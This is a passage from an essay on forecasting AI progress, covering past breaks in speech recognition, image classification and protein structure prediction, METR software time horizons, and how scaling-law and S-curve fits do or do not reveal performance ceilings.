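Error rates kept falling after the break. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, give the sequence on Switchboard as 14% a few years earlier, then 8.0%, 6.6%, 5.8% and, with their own system at IBM, 5.5%. At Microsoft, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) had reported 6.3% in September 2016. A forecast based on the plateau would have been much too pessimistic. Someone who instead expected the rate to fall by the same factor of about 2.5 over the next few years would have forecast about 2%, which was too optimistic. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives the best published result as 4.3%.

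Forecasting from the amount of training data would not have worked well either. Grace describes two studies of broadcast news in which the error rate fell by a constant number of points each time the training data grew by a constant factor. In 2003 Roger Moore extended such trends and estimated that reaching zero errors would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. The trend cannot continue past that point, because error rates would become negative, and extending it assumes the methods of 2003. IBM's 2017 system learned from just under 2,000 hours and reached an error rate of 5.5% on telephone conversation, which is harder to transcribe than broadcast news. This does not refute Moore's estimate, which was for zero errors, but it shows that the estimate was a poor guide to what a different method could do with the same amount of data.

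### Human parity and its critics

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, claimed that Microsoft's system made no more errors than professional transcribers. The usual estimate of the human error rate had been 4%, which the team traced to a "personal communication" without a known source. To get a better estimate, they added a NIST test from 2000, without comment, to the recordings that a commercial vendor transcribed for Microsoft every week. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. One part of the test consists of calls from Switchboard, and the other consists of more informal calls between friends and relatives, from a collection called CallHome.

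Saon and colleagues at IBM found Microsoft's estimate of the human error rate suspiciously high, so they ordered their own transcripts of the same recordings. Three transcribers with good track records spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a senior colleague checked their work.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
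| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The Switchboard part has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points is about 21 words. Both machines make more errors than IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard, and at least 50% more on CallHome. Both human figures are correct, but Microsoft measured routine commercial work and IBM measured careful work. Xiong and colleagues themselves cite a study of a later test in which very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. So the year machines reached human level depends on how much time the human transcribers had. The journal version, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2018), replaced "Achieving" with "Towards" in the title and described the human rate as that of "commercial bulk transcription".

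The machines' scores on the test were also inflated. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part also appear in the training data, and that their acoustic models are very good at memorising speech patterns from training. They therefore tested their systems on four other test sets that nobody had used for more than a decade. Improving one of their acoustic models cut its errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8% to 12% on the older sets, so the progress was real. But the improved model still got about 10% of the words wrong on the older sets, compared with 7.2% on Switchboard.

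In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), Awni Hannun gave a different reason for thinking that claims of human-level performance were too broad. Switchboard contains native speakers, mostly American, with little background noise and a separate recording of each person. Recognisers did much worse with accents, in moving cars and when people talked at once. Word error rates also treat all mistakes alike. Mishearing "Tuesday" as "today" in a proposal to meet counts the same as missing an "up" that doesn't change the meaning. Forecasts of Switchboard scores are therefore of limited help to anyone who wants to use speech recognition in a car, though Hannun's objection doesn't affect the record of those scores.

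Few insiders had expected the result so soon. Xuedong Huang, one of the Microsoft authors, wrote in a comment on the Language Log article that he had not believed parity was possible that year. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum wrote that in the 1980s he had expected usable products that understood typed sentences within ten years, and automatic transcription of connected speech in forty or fifty. He had thought machines could not transcribe speech without analysing its grammar and meaning, so he got the order wrong as well as the dates.

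### ImageNet before and after 2012

In the ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The winner's error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. Extending this trend on a logarithmic scale would have given about 24% for 2012, but a team under Geoffrey Hinton reached about 15% with a neural network. Grace reproduces an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, says that everyone else was at 25%. Without the Hinton team's entry, the results would have looked like the start of a plateau.

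At the earlier rate, the drop from 26% to 15% would have taken six or seven years, though that rate is based on only two results. Progress after 2012 was also faster, with the winner's error rate halving about every year and a half to below 4% by 2015. A forecaster who accepted the new level of 15% but kept the old rate of improvement would have predicted about 12% for 2015.

On the blog srconstantin, Constantin collected results for six other sets of images. Plotted as the logarithm of the error rate, they show clear improvement over time on all but one set, in some cases close to a straight line. The possible exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the best error rate fell from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took about another fifteen to reach 0.21%. That is 21 errors on a test of 10,000 digits, and some of those 21 digits cannot be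 read with confidence by people either. Faulty labels similarly account for part of the last few per cent of errors on ImageNet.

The 2012 result had clearer advance signs than the change in speech recognition. LeCun describes the winning method as his "good old convolutional net", a type of neural network that uses the layout of an image. Such networks had been among the best programs on MNIST since 1998. Hinton's team wrote very efficient code for graphics processors, which let them train a network on a large collection of photographs in about a week on one machine. They then spent eight months trying refinements. Neural networks had also just changed speech recognition. Earlier in 2012, Google researchers had used a very large network to achieve a reported 70% relative improvement on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories.

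But LeCun also writes that the victory stunned the whole field, even though its members knew about convolutional networks. In a related contest called PASCAL, in which programs had to find objects in photographs, progress had been slow in 2011 and scores on some kinds of object had fallen. To predict the victory, a forecaster would have had to judge that a method that had worked on tiny pictures of digits for fourteen years was about to work on ordinary photographs, and the ImageNet scores could not have supported that judgement.

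### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years since 1994, research groups in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The hardest targets are proteins with no similar known structure to use as a template.

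On those targets the best groups scored around 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. A forecaster extending the trend in 2016 would have predicted about 40 for both 2018 and 2020. In 2018, a forecaster could have predicted about 80 for 2020, much closer to the actual score, but only by assuming that a single gain of about 20 points would repeat.

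Thompson and colleagues, who also studied chess and Go, estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds 6.7 points to scores in protein structure prediction. They reviewed about 200 papers from the prediction contests but found usable compute figures for only five systems, including AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. Because the estimate relies on the results of those two systems, it does not show that those results could have been predicted, and excluding them leaves only three systems.

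Even someone who somehow had the figure in 2018 would have gone wrong. Across the five systems, compute grew by about 145% a year, or roughly sixfold in two years. A sixfold increase is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so the forecast for 2020 would have been

60 + 0.78 × 6.7 ≈ 65.

The actual score was 87. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 27 points would take ten thousand times as much. The estimate is also very uncertain, since with a standard error of 1.47 and only five systems, the 95% range runs from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase. Compute followed no clear trend over time in these data, so a forecaster could not have known how much the next entry would use. As with the chess ratings, the fit cannot separate the effect of compute from that of the new methods that came with it.

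Someone who followed the contest closely before 2018 would have had better clues to future progress than the flat headline scores. Groups had become much better at predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, although this had not yet produced much better complete structures. They compared the sequences of related proteins and looked for amino acids that change together, because these are often close to each other in the folded protein. Neural networks had begun to improve these predictions, and the first AlphaFold built on the same idea.

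AlphaFold 2's success on single proteins in 2020 was not a reliable guide to how fast related tasks would improve. In the 2022 round, predictions for complexes of several proteins improved greatly as groups adapted AlphaFold 2 to them. Older methods still did better than neural networks for RNA, a different kind of chain molecule, and for small molecules that bind to proteins (ligands). AlphaFold 3 and similar systems have since made progress on ligands. RNA remained difficult in the 2024 round when no similar structure was available, probably in part because laboratories have worked out far fewer RNA structures that systems can learn from.

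### Software tasks and their length

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in software work by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

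Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then *t* days after that release it is 60 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its predicted horizon depends heavily on which years one uses to estimate the doubling time.

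| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | about 3 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | about 6 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 15 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours. The shortest record gave the best forecast. The forecast from the long record, which a cautious forecaster would normally trust most, was too low by a factor of four.

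The starting figure of 60 minutes, from January, is not fully comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR changed its calculations in March 2026. The change lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If it lowered the result for Opus 4.6 by the full 20%, the earlier method would have given 15 hours, almost exactly the forecast from the 89-day trend.

The other correction counts against that forecast. METR estimated the 89-day doubling time in January 2026, from data that included most of the year being forecast, so nobody could have used it in February 2025. A fairer test starts with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January table. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later, when the 89-day trend gives a horizon of about 9½ hours and the 207-day trend gives just under 7. The measured 12 hours is above both, though measurements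 of such long horizons are very uncertain, and a single model is weak evidence.

Cyber tasks show the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend too, as the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). A defender who had planned with the first estimate would have expected task length to grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year, less than half the factor of 5.9 implied by the second.

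METR's newest results cannot show whether the growth of time horizons has changed pace again. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

### What the breaks had in common

Speech recognition, image classification and protein structure prediction all changed pace when researchers adopted a different method that made better use of data and computing power. The method was seldom new. Neural networks for speech and convolutional networks for images both dated back to at least the 1990s. Since then, graphics processors had made training much faster, and researchers had assembled large collections of labelled examples. For proteins, laboratories had spent decades determining the structures AlphaFold learned from, and DeepMind could put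 a large, well-funded team on the problem, as it had with AlphaGo.

The cause of the faster growth in software tasks is less certain. It coincided with the release in 2024 of models trained, by rewarding correct answers, to work through problems at length before answering. Spending on AI was also rising quickly, and METR's series alone is not enough to separate their effects. Unlike the other changes, this one was an increase in the rate of growth rather than a sudden step.

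This mechanism explains how Fortner could read the data correctly and still be wrong about the future. He reported that more data and computing power no longer helped, which was plausible for Gaussian mixtures, but he applied it to speech recognition as a whole. Others generalised in the same way about machine learning. Grace, writing in 2013, found "steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy in many areas. A researcher she quotes said that simple techniques typically bring quick gains, large amounts of data and careful tuning bring some more, and after that "things get really tough". His example was a program from 1979 that extracted about 40% of the facts from certain news stories, while systems 35 years later managed about 65% on similar tasks. This may well describe progress within one method, but it is little help in predicting when another method will replace it.

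It is also hard to tell where a new method will help next. In an early 2017 review of the evidence on srconstantin, Constantin found that neural networks had caused clear jumps in performance on speech and images, but not on language tasks such as answering questions or recognising paraphrases. She speculated that they might suit sensory data better than symbols. Within a few years, however, neural networks trained on large amounts of text had overtaken the earlier methods on those language tasks as well.

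Most of the breaks had visible precursors: a 16% improvement on a small speech task, fourteen years of good results on handwritten digits, and better predictions of which parts of a protein touch. A forecaster who followed methods as well as scores would have had reason to widen the range of likely outcomes, but would have found it much harder to name the year. These precursors are also easy to find now because we know that breaks followed. Nobody has counted the methods that produced a promising early gain on a small task but no later break, so we don't know how often such gains are followed by one.

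The four series are a biased sample for the same reason, since they are well known partly because their trends changed. They can show that a ten-year plateau may end within a year or two, but not how many plateaus end that way. The sizes of such breaks are also hard to compare. AI Impacts measures them in years of earlier progress, which is unreliable after a plateau because the earlier rate is close to zero. If speech recognisers' error rate had been falling by a tenth of a point a year, the 8.9-point drop that Seide and colleagues measured would count as 89 years of progress. At a hundredth of a point a year it would count as 890, and the data from the 2000s are too rough to tell these two rates apart.

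## Controlled scaling experiments, and whether a ceiling shows early

A controlled scaling experiment can separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, which historical records such as the chess ratings cannot do. Researchers keep the method fixed and measure performance as they vary one input, such as compute, training data or model size. They fit a curve to the smaller runs, then check it against a larger run left out of the fit.

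In controlled scaling experiments, performance often improves very regularly when only one input changes. Researchers have been much less successful at predicting from small runs where the improvement will end.

### How a fit estimates the final level

For training loss, the usual curve is the scaling law

*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*).

As before, *E* is the irreducible error and *C* is compute. Researchers also use the same form with the amount of data or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of compute. The constant *a* is the reducible error when *C* is 1, and the exponent *b* determines how fast that error shrinks as *C* grows.

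Suppose that runs with *C* = 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 3.50, 2.50 and 1.90. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 1.00 and the second by 0.60. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 60% as much as the one before, the loss will be 1.54 at *C* = 1,000 and will eventually level off at 1.00. That limit is the estimate of *E*, although the lowest loss in any run was 1.90.

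This estimate depends entirely on how quickly the gains shrink, so small errors in the losses can change it a lot. If the third loss is off by up to 0.02 in either direction, the forecast for *C* = 1,000 ranges from 1.50 to 1.58, but the estimate of *E* ranges from 0.87 to 1.12. The loss at the next step is easier to predict than the final level, even when the formula is exactly right.

### Power laws in four fields

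Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran an early large scaling experiment, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They chose neural networks that matched the best published results in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they roughly doubled the amount of training data at each step, until the largest set was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. At each step they searched for the model size that worked best and measured its error on examples not used in training. The experiments used the equivalent of about 50 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

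Error followed a power law in the amount of data in all four fields. Theorists had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. This difference greatly affects how much data is needed to reduce error by a given factor. The following figures assume a pure power law with no irreducible error.

| Exponent | Error left after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
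|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (common prediction from theory) | 71% | 4 times |
| 0.35 (steepest measured) | 78% | 7 times |
| 0.128 (translation) | 92% | about 225 times |
| 0.07 (shallowest measured) | 95% | about 20,000 times |

Researchers could therefore predict the shape of the curve in advance, but they had to measure its slope for each task. Within a field, better network designs lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. If that holds generally, a slope measured with one design remains useful for the next, though the finding covers only the designs that Hestness and colleagues tried.

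In their translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues kept the model at a fixed size of 17 or 48 million parameters and added data until the error began to level off. A power law plus a constant fitted the results with a typical deviation below 0.6%. They interpret the constant as the error that remains once a model of that size has no capacity left to learn more, though it could easily be mistaken for the irreducible error of translation. Larger models can use the extra data, which is why developers usually increase model size and data together.

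The constant in a fitted curve therefore reflects whatever limit the experiment left in place, which may be the size of the model rather than the nature of the task. Theory did little to help distinguish the two. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that theorists had rigorously explained the power law, but not why error levels off at the low end.

Predictions of the loss also depend on how the small runs are chosen and which curve is fitted to them. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares common ways of doing both, for language models and for models that match images with text. To avoid thousands of new training runs, the researchers used a statistical model of more than 12,000 saved checkpoints, copies of models at various stages of training. They predicted the lowest achievable loss at 20 times the largest compute in the fit. No combination of sampling and fitting was best for both kinds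 of model. With one way of choosing the runs, a simple power law gave the better forecast for language models, but a formula with separate terms for model size and data was better for image-text models. A forecaster would have to know which formula to use before seeing the large run.

### Board games with a known ceiling

Perfect play sets the ceiling in board games, and in small games a program can find it. Researchers can therefore check whether the results of weaker programs at all indicate where the ceiling is.

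*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the task as well as the compute, using boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns only by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and rated them through some 700 million games.

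On each board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stays at the level of random play at first, then rises by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute until play is perfect. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed to start improving by about 4, and the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Going from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 therefore multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7⁴, or about 2,400. Curves that Jones fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank roughly exponentially as he added boards to the fit.

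This result is unusually strong because it predicts performance on a harder task from performance on easier ones. But Jones took the ceiling from MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, rather than inferring it from a slowdown in the ratings. He set MoHex's rating to zero and made every fitted curve stop there. The gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo with each step in board size, which suggests one way to anticipate the ceiling on a larger board. That estimate relies on the known ceilings of smaller boards, and a forecaster could not get it from the early part of the larger board's own curve.

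Jones also found that training compute and compute used during play can substitute for each other. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until it was examining only a single position. A curve of rating against training compute therefore applies to one amount of search, because letting the program search longer changes its rating without further training.

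Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago. A player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four but up to 288 in Pentago, yet when they expressed playing strength as a power of training compute, the exponent was 0.55 in both games. An exponent of 1 corresponds to 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, so 0.55 is about 220 Elo. By the same calculation, they put the exponent for Hex at roughly 1.3, and they do not know why it is more than twice as high. Someone who had studied only Connect Four and Pentago might well have expected the same exponent in Hex.

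Larger networks also improved steadily, and the improvement barely slowed before perfect play. In Connect Four, the ratings stayed close to a straight line until the programs were within 10 Elo of a perfect player. A program that close would score about 0.49 per game on average against perfect play, compared with 0.50 for an equal player. Anyone watching only the ratings would have had no warning of the ceiling until there was hardly anything left to gain.

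Performance can also start to fall as networks grow, even well below the ceiling. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on checkers and Oware, an African board game. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline did not happen because the networks had reached perfect play.

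The likely explanation is the mix of positions the networks learned from. In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill the board, so late positions vary enormously. In Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which then appear very often in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks became better at judging these simple endings and worse at judging openings, which matter far more. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then got worse as training continued. Neumann and Gros have not proved that this caused the fall in ratings, but whatever the cause, a forecast based on the small networks would have missed the fall, because they followed a clean trend with no sign of it.

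### S-curves for scores with a maximum

For scores that cannot exceed 100%, such as the share of problems solved, researchers often fit an S-curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, applied one to reinforcement learning. In their version of this training, a language model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The curve is

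*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after training compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its success on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for an hour) and then trained to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the curve. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A larger model also stayed near its predicted curve when they fitted the results up to 16,000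 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000.

The estimates were also stable. Three runs with the same settings gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. For the long training run, leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours did not change the estimate of 0.645, and fitting all the data up to 100,000 GPU-hours raised it only to 0.655.

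This is good evidence that a ceiling can be predicted before a run reaches it, but the prediction came late in the run. Khatri and colleagues considered only curves with midpoints of up to 40,000 GPU-hours, so on any curve they could have chosen, the model had made more than half of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. They also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. Their estimate of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the range's limits did not determine it, but the procedure excluded in advance some of the curves that are hardest to tell apart early in a run.

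The tests also extrapolate to only two to three times the compute used for fitting. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased the compute for this kind of training more than tenfold between its reasoning model o1 and a successor, o3. A forecast that holds for one doubling is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but it has not been tested over the much larger increases that can separate generations of models.

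### Why early results do not fix the ceiling

Two systems can have almost identical early scores and very different ceilings. This happens, for example, with two S-curves that both have *R*₀ = 0 and *B* = 1, if one has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 10 units of compute, and the other has a ceiling of 0.9 and a midpoint of 15.

| Compute *C* | Score with *A* = 0.6, *C*mid = 10 | Score with *A* = 0.9, *C*mid = 15 |
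|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| 100 | 0.545 | 0.783 |

Up to *C* = 2, the two systems' scores differ by at most 0.006. That difference is too small to detect with a test of 1,000 questions, each answered once, because chance alone typically moves a score of 0.10 by about 0.009. At *C* = 100, the scores differ by 0.24.

This is because the formula gives a score of approximately (*A*/*C*mid) · *C* when *C* is far below *C*mid. Early results therefore reveal the ratio of the ceiling to the midpoint, which is 0.06 for both systems, but give almost no information about either number separately, so a high ceiling far away looks the same as a low ceiling nearby. The data contain much information about the ceiling only once the curve begins to bend.

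One can also calculate how much the uncertainty shrinks as the curve bends. Suppose a forecaster somehow knows that *R*₀ = 0 and *B* = 1, and measures the score *R*₁ at some level of compute and *R*₂ at twice that level. The ceiling then follows from

1/*A* = 2/*R*₂ − 1/*R*₁.

For the system with a true ceiling of 0.6, an error of half a percentage point in the second score has the following effect.

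| Compute at the two measurements | True scores | Estimated ceiling if the second score is 0.005 too low | Estimated ceiling if it is 0.005 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.055 and 0.100 | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.400 and 0.480 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The early measurements are consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 37% to an impossible 140%. The later measurements have the same error but locate the ceiling to within two percentage points. More measurements help, but in practice the forecaster must also estimate *B* and often *R*₀, which makes the ceiling harder to estimate.

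The same difficulty affects S-curves fitted to data on any technology, such as the share of households that own a telephone. If adoption has reached 5% and is still accelerating, the data are compatible with a final level of 40% or 90%. Forecasters using such data usually have a harder task than Khatri and colleagues, because they may have only one figure a year and cannot rerun history to measure the noise. They must also assume that prices, competing products and production methods will not change the curve before it levels off.

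The choice of curve adds another source of error. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law that levels off at *A* to the same long run. Fitted to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 0.74. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to results from much later in training, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The power law and the S-curve become almost the same at high compute, so their estimates differ because of the earlier part of the curve. The S-curve was the better choice here, but confirming that required results from the rest of the run.

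### Confirmation from experiments in 2026

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using language models trained on chess with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The last stage was reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in which a model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

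They wanted to know how earlier training affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, and the ceiling *A* would have been a natural measure. But most of their runs ended before the curve levelled off, and they concluded that the ceiling "cannot be identified reliably" without runs long enough to reach saturation. The data determined the S-curve well enough only for the 20-million-parameter model. For the main analysis they instead used a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to the score.

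The straight line worked well for comparing models within the range that Shen and colleagues tested. It could also predict the results of runs they had left out of the fit, provided they knew the model's loss from its earlier training. But the line must fail at some point, because it has no ceiling and no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. It had already begun to fail on the easier puzzles, where the strongest models were close to a plateau and their measured rate of improvement dropped. Shen and colleagues therefore describe the relation as a local trend.

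Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve and the straight line directly. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, both curves fitted the data very closely and were often almost indistinguishable.

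After step 200, the results depended on the training data. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly along the straight line. The model also trained on coding problems began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better on several tests, including two in mathematics. The better curve therefore differed between two runs that started from the same model and used nearly the same problems, and a close fit to the early results was not enough to identify it.

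Forecasts to about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning. Scores on individual tests also fluctuated more than the average. Forecasting one narrow task may therefore be harder than forecasting an average over many, because some of the irregularities on separate tests cancel out in the average.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why neither curve fits clearly better early on. They use a simplified description of reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model more likely to choose reasoning strategies that work. Under this description, both the S-curve and the straight line closely approximate the true path over a limited range, with a maximum error that shrinks in proportion to the square of the range's width. If this description is roughly right, either curve should fit well over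 a short range, so a good fit there provides little evidence about what happens beyond it.

### One recipe on one set of problems

*A* is the score that a particular training recipe would approach on a particular kind of problem if compute kept increasing, so even an accurate estimate of it doesn't establish the highest score that any method could reach. In an example from Khatri and colleagues, a small technical correction raised the apparent ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

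The correction concerned numerical precision. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, one group of processors runs the model to produce answers, and another updates the model based on those answers. The two groups use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same word. The training procedure depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small discrepancies can distort what the model learns. The researchers had both groups calculate the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits. The fitted ceiling rose by 9 percentage points, with the same problems and model size.

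Both ceilings are extrapolations, and the original procedure became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the correction from their finished recipe for the same 8-billion-parameter model, the ceiling hardly changed, presumably because other improvements had already made training more stable. On a larger model, the correction helped again. So one cannot predict a combined ceiling by adding up the effects of separate improvements.

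Other changes raised the ceiling too. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Allowing the model to write longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the final level. Training on larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A developer who compared these settings after a short run would have picked the wrong ones. Some other choices, such as how to average the training signal over answers, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

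The choice of problems is just as important. Khatri and colleagues measured their ceilings on problems from the same collection they used for training. With smaller batches, the model kept improving on these problems while its scores on other mathematics tests stopped rising, so neither curve gives the ceiling for mathematics in general.

Fitted ceilings are still useful for choosing between recipes. Khatri and colleagues used them to find methods that start slowly but do better with more compute, without running every candidate to the end. Fitted ceilings are much less suitable for forecasting a whole field, because people will try recipes that nobody has fitted yet.

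In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They measured the share of a fixed set of 3,323 problems that the model had solved at any point during training. They tried three forms of ordinary reinforcement learning and fitted the same kind of S-curve to the results to estimate a ceiling for the best of the three.

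The new method added practice problems. For each statement the model had not yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote a related but easier one, and a third copy judged whether it was relevant and clearly stated. Failed attempts earn no reward, so the practice problems gave the model something to learn from when it could not solve the original. The new method passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own fitted ceiling was 7% higher.

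The statistical uncertainty in these fits was small. When Bailey and colleagues randomly dropped half of the data points, the estimated ceiling changed by only 1.1%. That figure measures how precisely the data determine the curve for one method, so nobody could have used it to predict that a different method would pass the ceiling. Bailey and colleagues also note that nobody can observe the true final level of a run, and they treat the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long experiments, not a replacement.

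## Predicting a general model's score on a single task

Developers train a chess engine to play well, which is what its rating measures. A language model learns to predict text, and its score on a test of algebra or reading comprehension is a by-product. Developers can forecast a large model's training loss quite well from small models, but forecasting its score on a particular task is much harder, and researchers disagree about how often it can be done.

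### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Forecasters usually predict a task score in two steps. First, they fit a scaling law to small models and use it to predict the large model's loss. Then they fit a second curve, often an S-curve, to the small models' losses and task scores, and read off the score at the predicted loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models, predicting the loss on the test's correct answers instead of the loss on general text.

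Some evidence supports predicting a model's task score from its loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had reached the same loss, some with more parameters and some with more training text. Their task scores were the same, as long as the models shared a design and learned from the same collection of text.

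The relation changes with the training text. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models of the same design on different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other data. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Published models with equal losses also scored differently.

Ge and colleagues blame the averaging of the loss, which gives every token equal weight. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting place names or the results of sums, but only the second helps with algebra. Their predictions improved when they gave more weight to the tokens that mattered for a task, with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points.

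Even if the loss reflects the right skills, the score can stay near zero while the loss falls steadily, as Fogelson and colleagues describe for long answers. If an answer needs ten independent steps, the chance of getting it right is the per-step accuracy to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
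| 0.60 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 120 |

On a test of 200 questions that each take ten steps, raising accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.60 adds about one correct answer, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 50. A forecaster whose small models all fall between 0.50 and 0.60 per step sees scores near zero and has no trend to extend. Measuring the steps separately would help, but small errors in the per-step forecast still become large errors in the score. If the forecast for the large model is 0.95 per step and could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the model's score could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.74.

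### The dispute over sudden abilities

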